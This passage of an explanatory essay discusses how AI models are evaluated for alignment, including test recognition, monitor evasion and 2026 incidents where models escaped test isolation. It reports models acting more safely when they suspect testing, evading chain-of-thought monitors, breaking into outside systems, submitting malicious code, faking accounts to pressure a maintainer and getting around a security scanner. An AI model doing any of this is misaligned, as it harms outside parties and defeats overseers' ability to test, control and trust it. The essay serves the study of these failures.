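The larger difficulty is that the models often recognized that they were being tested. The reasoning they write before answering, called a chain of thought, sometimes included the observation that the situation looked like an alignment evaluation. When the researchers intervened on this reasoning, awareness of being tested made covert actions less common, and unawareness made them more common. The researchers could not rule out that test recognition explained part of the improvement.

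A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let r be the share of test cases that the model recognizes as tests. Then

measured rate = r × rate in recognized tests + (1 − r) × rate in unrecognized tests

If the model rarely mistakes real work for a test, the last rate is the one developers care about. In the table below, the measured rates come from the study of o3, and the other figures are invented.

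| | Tests recognized | Covert actions when recognized | Covert actions when unrecognized | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| After training, possibility A | 50% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| After training, possibility B | 90% | 0% | 4% | 0.4% |
| After training, possibility C | 97% | 0% | 13.3% | 0.4% |

The same measured rate is consistent with a large improvement (possibility A), a moderate one (B) or almost none (C). Possibility C is extreme, and the study gives no reason to think it is true. But a held-out test alone doesn't distinguish between the three, because a model that hasn't learned the questions can still recognize the test's general style.

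Counting how often the model mentions being tested gives at best a lower bound on r, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The problem has grown since 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of test recognition than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it is better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz believes that GPT-6 Astra already recognized many tests silently.

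One partial remedy is to test models on real work. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a deployment simulation, which replays employees' past requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, with the new model in place of the old one. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks should be harder to recognize as tests because they began as ordinary work. The mix of tasks also roughly matches real use, unlike the mix in a stress-test suite.

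The number of flags depends on both how much misbehaviour occurs and how much of it the monitor detects, so half as many flags may not mean half as much misbehaviour. If detection fell from 80% to 60%, half as many flags would mean that misbehaviour fell by only a third. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, although the size of this effect in the simulation is unclear. Replayed work is also unlikely to include rare emergencies, so developers still need deliberately difficult tests.

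OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) groups the company's methods into three kinds: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers actively look for failures. Combining them makes sense because they have different weaknesses. A model may recognize a fixed test but not a replayed task, and an auditor may provoke behaviour that rarely occurs in either. The combination is weaker if one ability, such as hiding intentions from anyone who reads its reasoning, helps the model get past several methods.

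### Automating the repair

Researchers need a lot of time to write a test for each fault and find training that fixes it. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiment, described earlier, AI agents automated the search for training that works. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

With roughly 150 attempts per fault, the reliability of the result depends on how the researchers measured the gains. Suppose that none of 150 methods had any effect and that their scores differed only by independent chance errors. The best one would still appear to improve the model by about 2.6 standard errors. The experiment used three kinds of measure, which differ in how far luck can inflate them:

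| Measure | Use in the experiment | Apparent gain from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks whose scores the agents saw | Guiding the search | About 2.6 standard errors for the best of 150 methods |
| Hidden benchmark | Choosing among the leading methods | About 1.2 standard errors if the researchers chose among five |
| Audits by another AI system | Final evaluation only | None |

The hidden benchmark was a clean test of the method with the best visible score, because the researchers had not used the hidden result to rank it first. The method brought an improvement on all ten faults, which would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 experiments if it were equally likely to help or harm each time. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to help choose a method, so the audits are better evidence about the chosen method. Most of the audits also showed an improvement.

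The gains therefore look real for these faults and these models. But the method needs tests that detect the fault, and the paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures. Such agents could not have prevented the GPT-4o problem of April 2025 using OpenAI's release tests alone, because those tests included no sycophancy score to improve. They would have similar difficulty with a model that misbehaves only when it detects no signs of testing. Training could even appear to fix such a model if it made the model better at recognizing the agents' benchmarks.

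The audits partly address this because they look quite different from the benchmarks. However, an AI auditor may miss the same things as the AI agents that designed the training, especially if both are versions of one model. Having people read a sample of the audit conversations would be a more independent check.

### Tests that reach real systems

Unlike a simulated drone, a language model that can run programs and use the internet may affect the real world during a test. In 2026, several tests of models' hacking abilities affected outside systems.

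During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July, an unreleased OpenAI model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names the incident as one reason for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

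Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it.

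The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. Its testers gave a Claude model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

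A developer who knows only that a model recognizes tests can't tell whether the results overstate or understate its safety. In the anti-scheming study, models behaved better when they thought they were being tested, so tests could make them look safer than they were, which is the usual concern. In Anthropic's incidents, however, believing that nothing was real may have made the models more willing to attack.

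The institute tested this by replaying its scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often described attacking as harmful when asked separately. This makes it less likely that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, but the model may not have believed what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay but also said more often that they were being tested, so their improvement is uncertain for the same reason as in the anti-scheming study.

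Testers have a reason to remove safeguards, since they want to know what the model would do without them. As a result, the tests most likely to provoke an attack may run with the least protection. OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which occurred while the model was running in the laboratory without them.

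Running more tests also increases the risk of harm outside the test environment. A strict gate requires 2,995 clean episodes. If one test episode in 10,000 reached an outside system, running that many would carry a 26% chance of at least one such incident. Developers should therefore weigh possible harm to others when planning tests. They also need a gate before testing, to establish that the isolation works, as well as one before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes going further and requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

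OpenAI's isolation of its models failed again on 20 September, although the company had strengthened its systems. A model working on a training task found a limited route to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

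OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞. But on 20 September, most of the delay came after a person had started to investigate. Stopping the output faster helps only if someone quickly decides to do it, or if the system stops the work automatically. OpenAI says its monitoring now stops the work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

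Developers can learn from these failures. After other incidents, including one in which a model took a series of steps to get around a security scanner, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment, turned the incidents into evaluations, and started monitoring whole sequences of actions. Each step had looked acceptable by itself, so a monitor that judged single actions could miss the problem. Incident-based tests are based on real events, but they need the isolation that the original test should have had. A sealed copy with no live connections is safer for everyone outside, but the model may recognize it as a test if it looks artificial.
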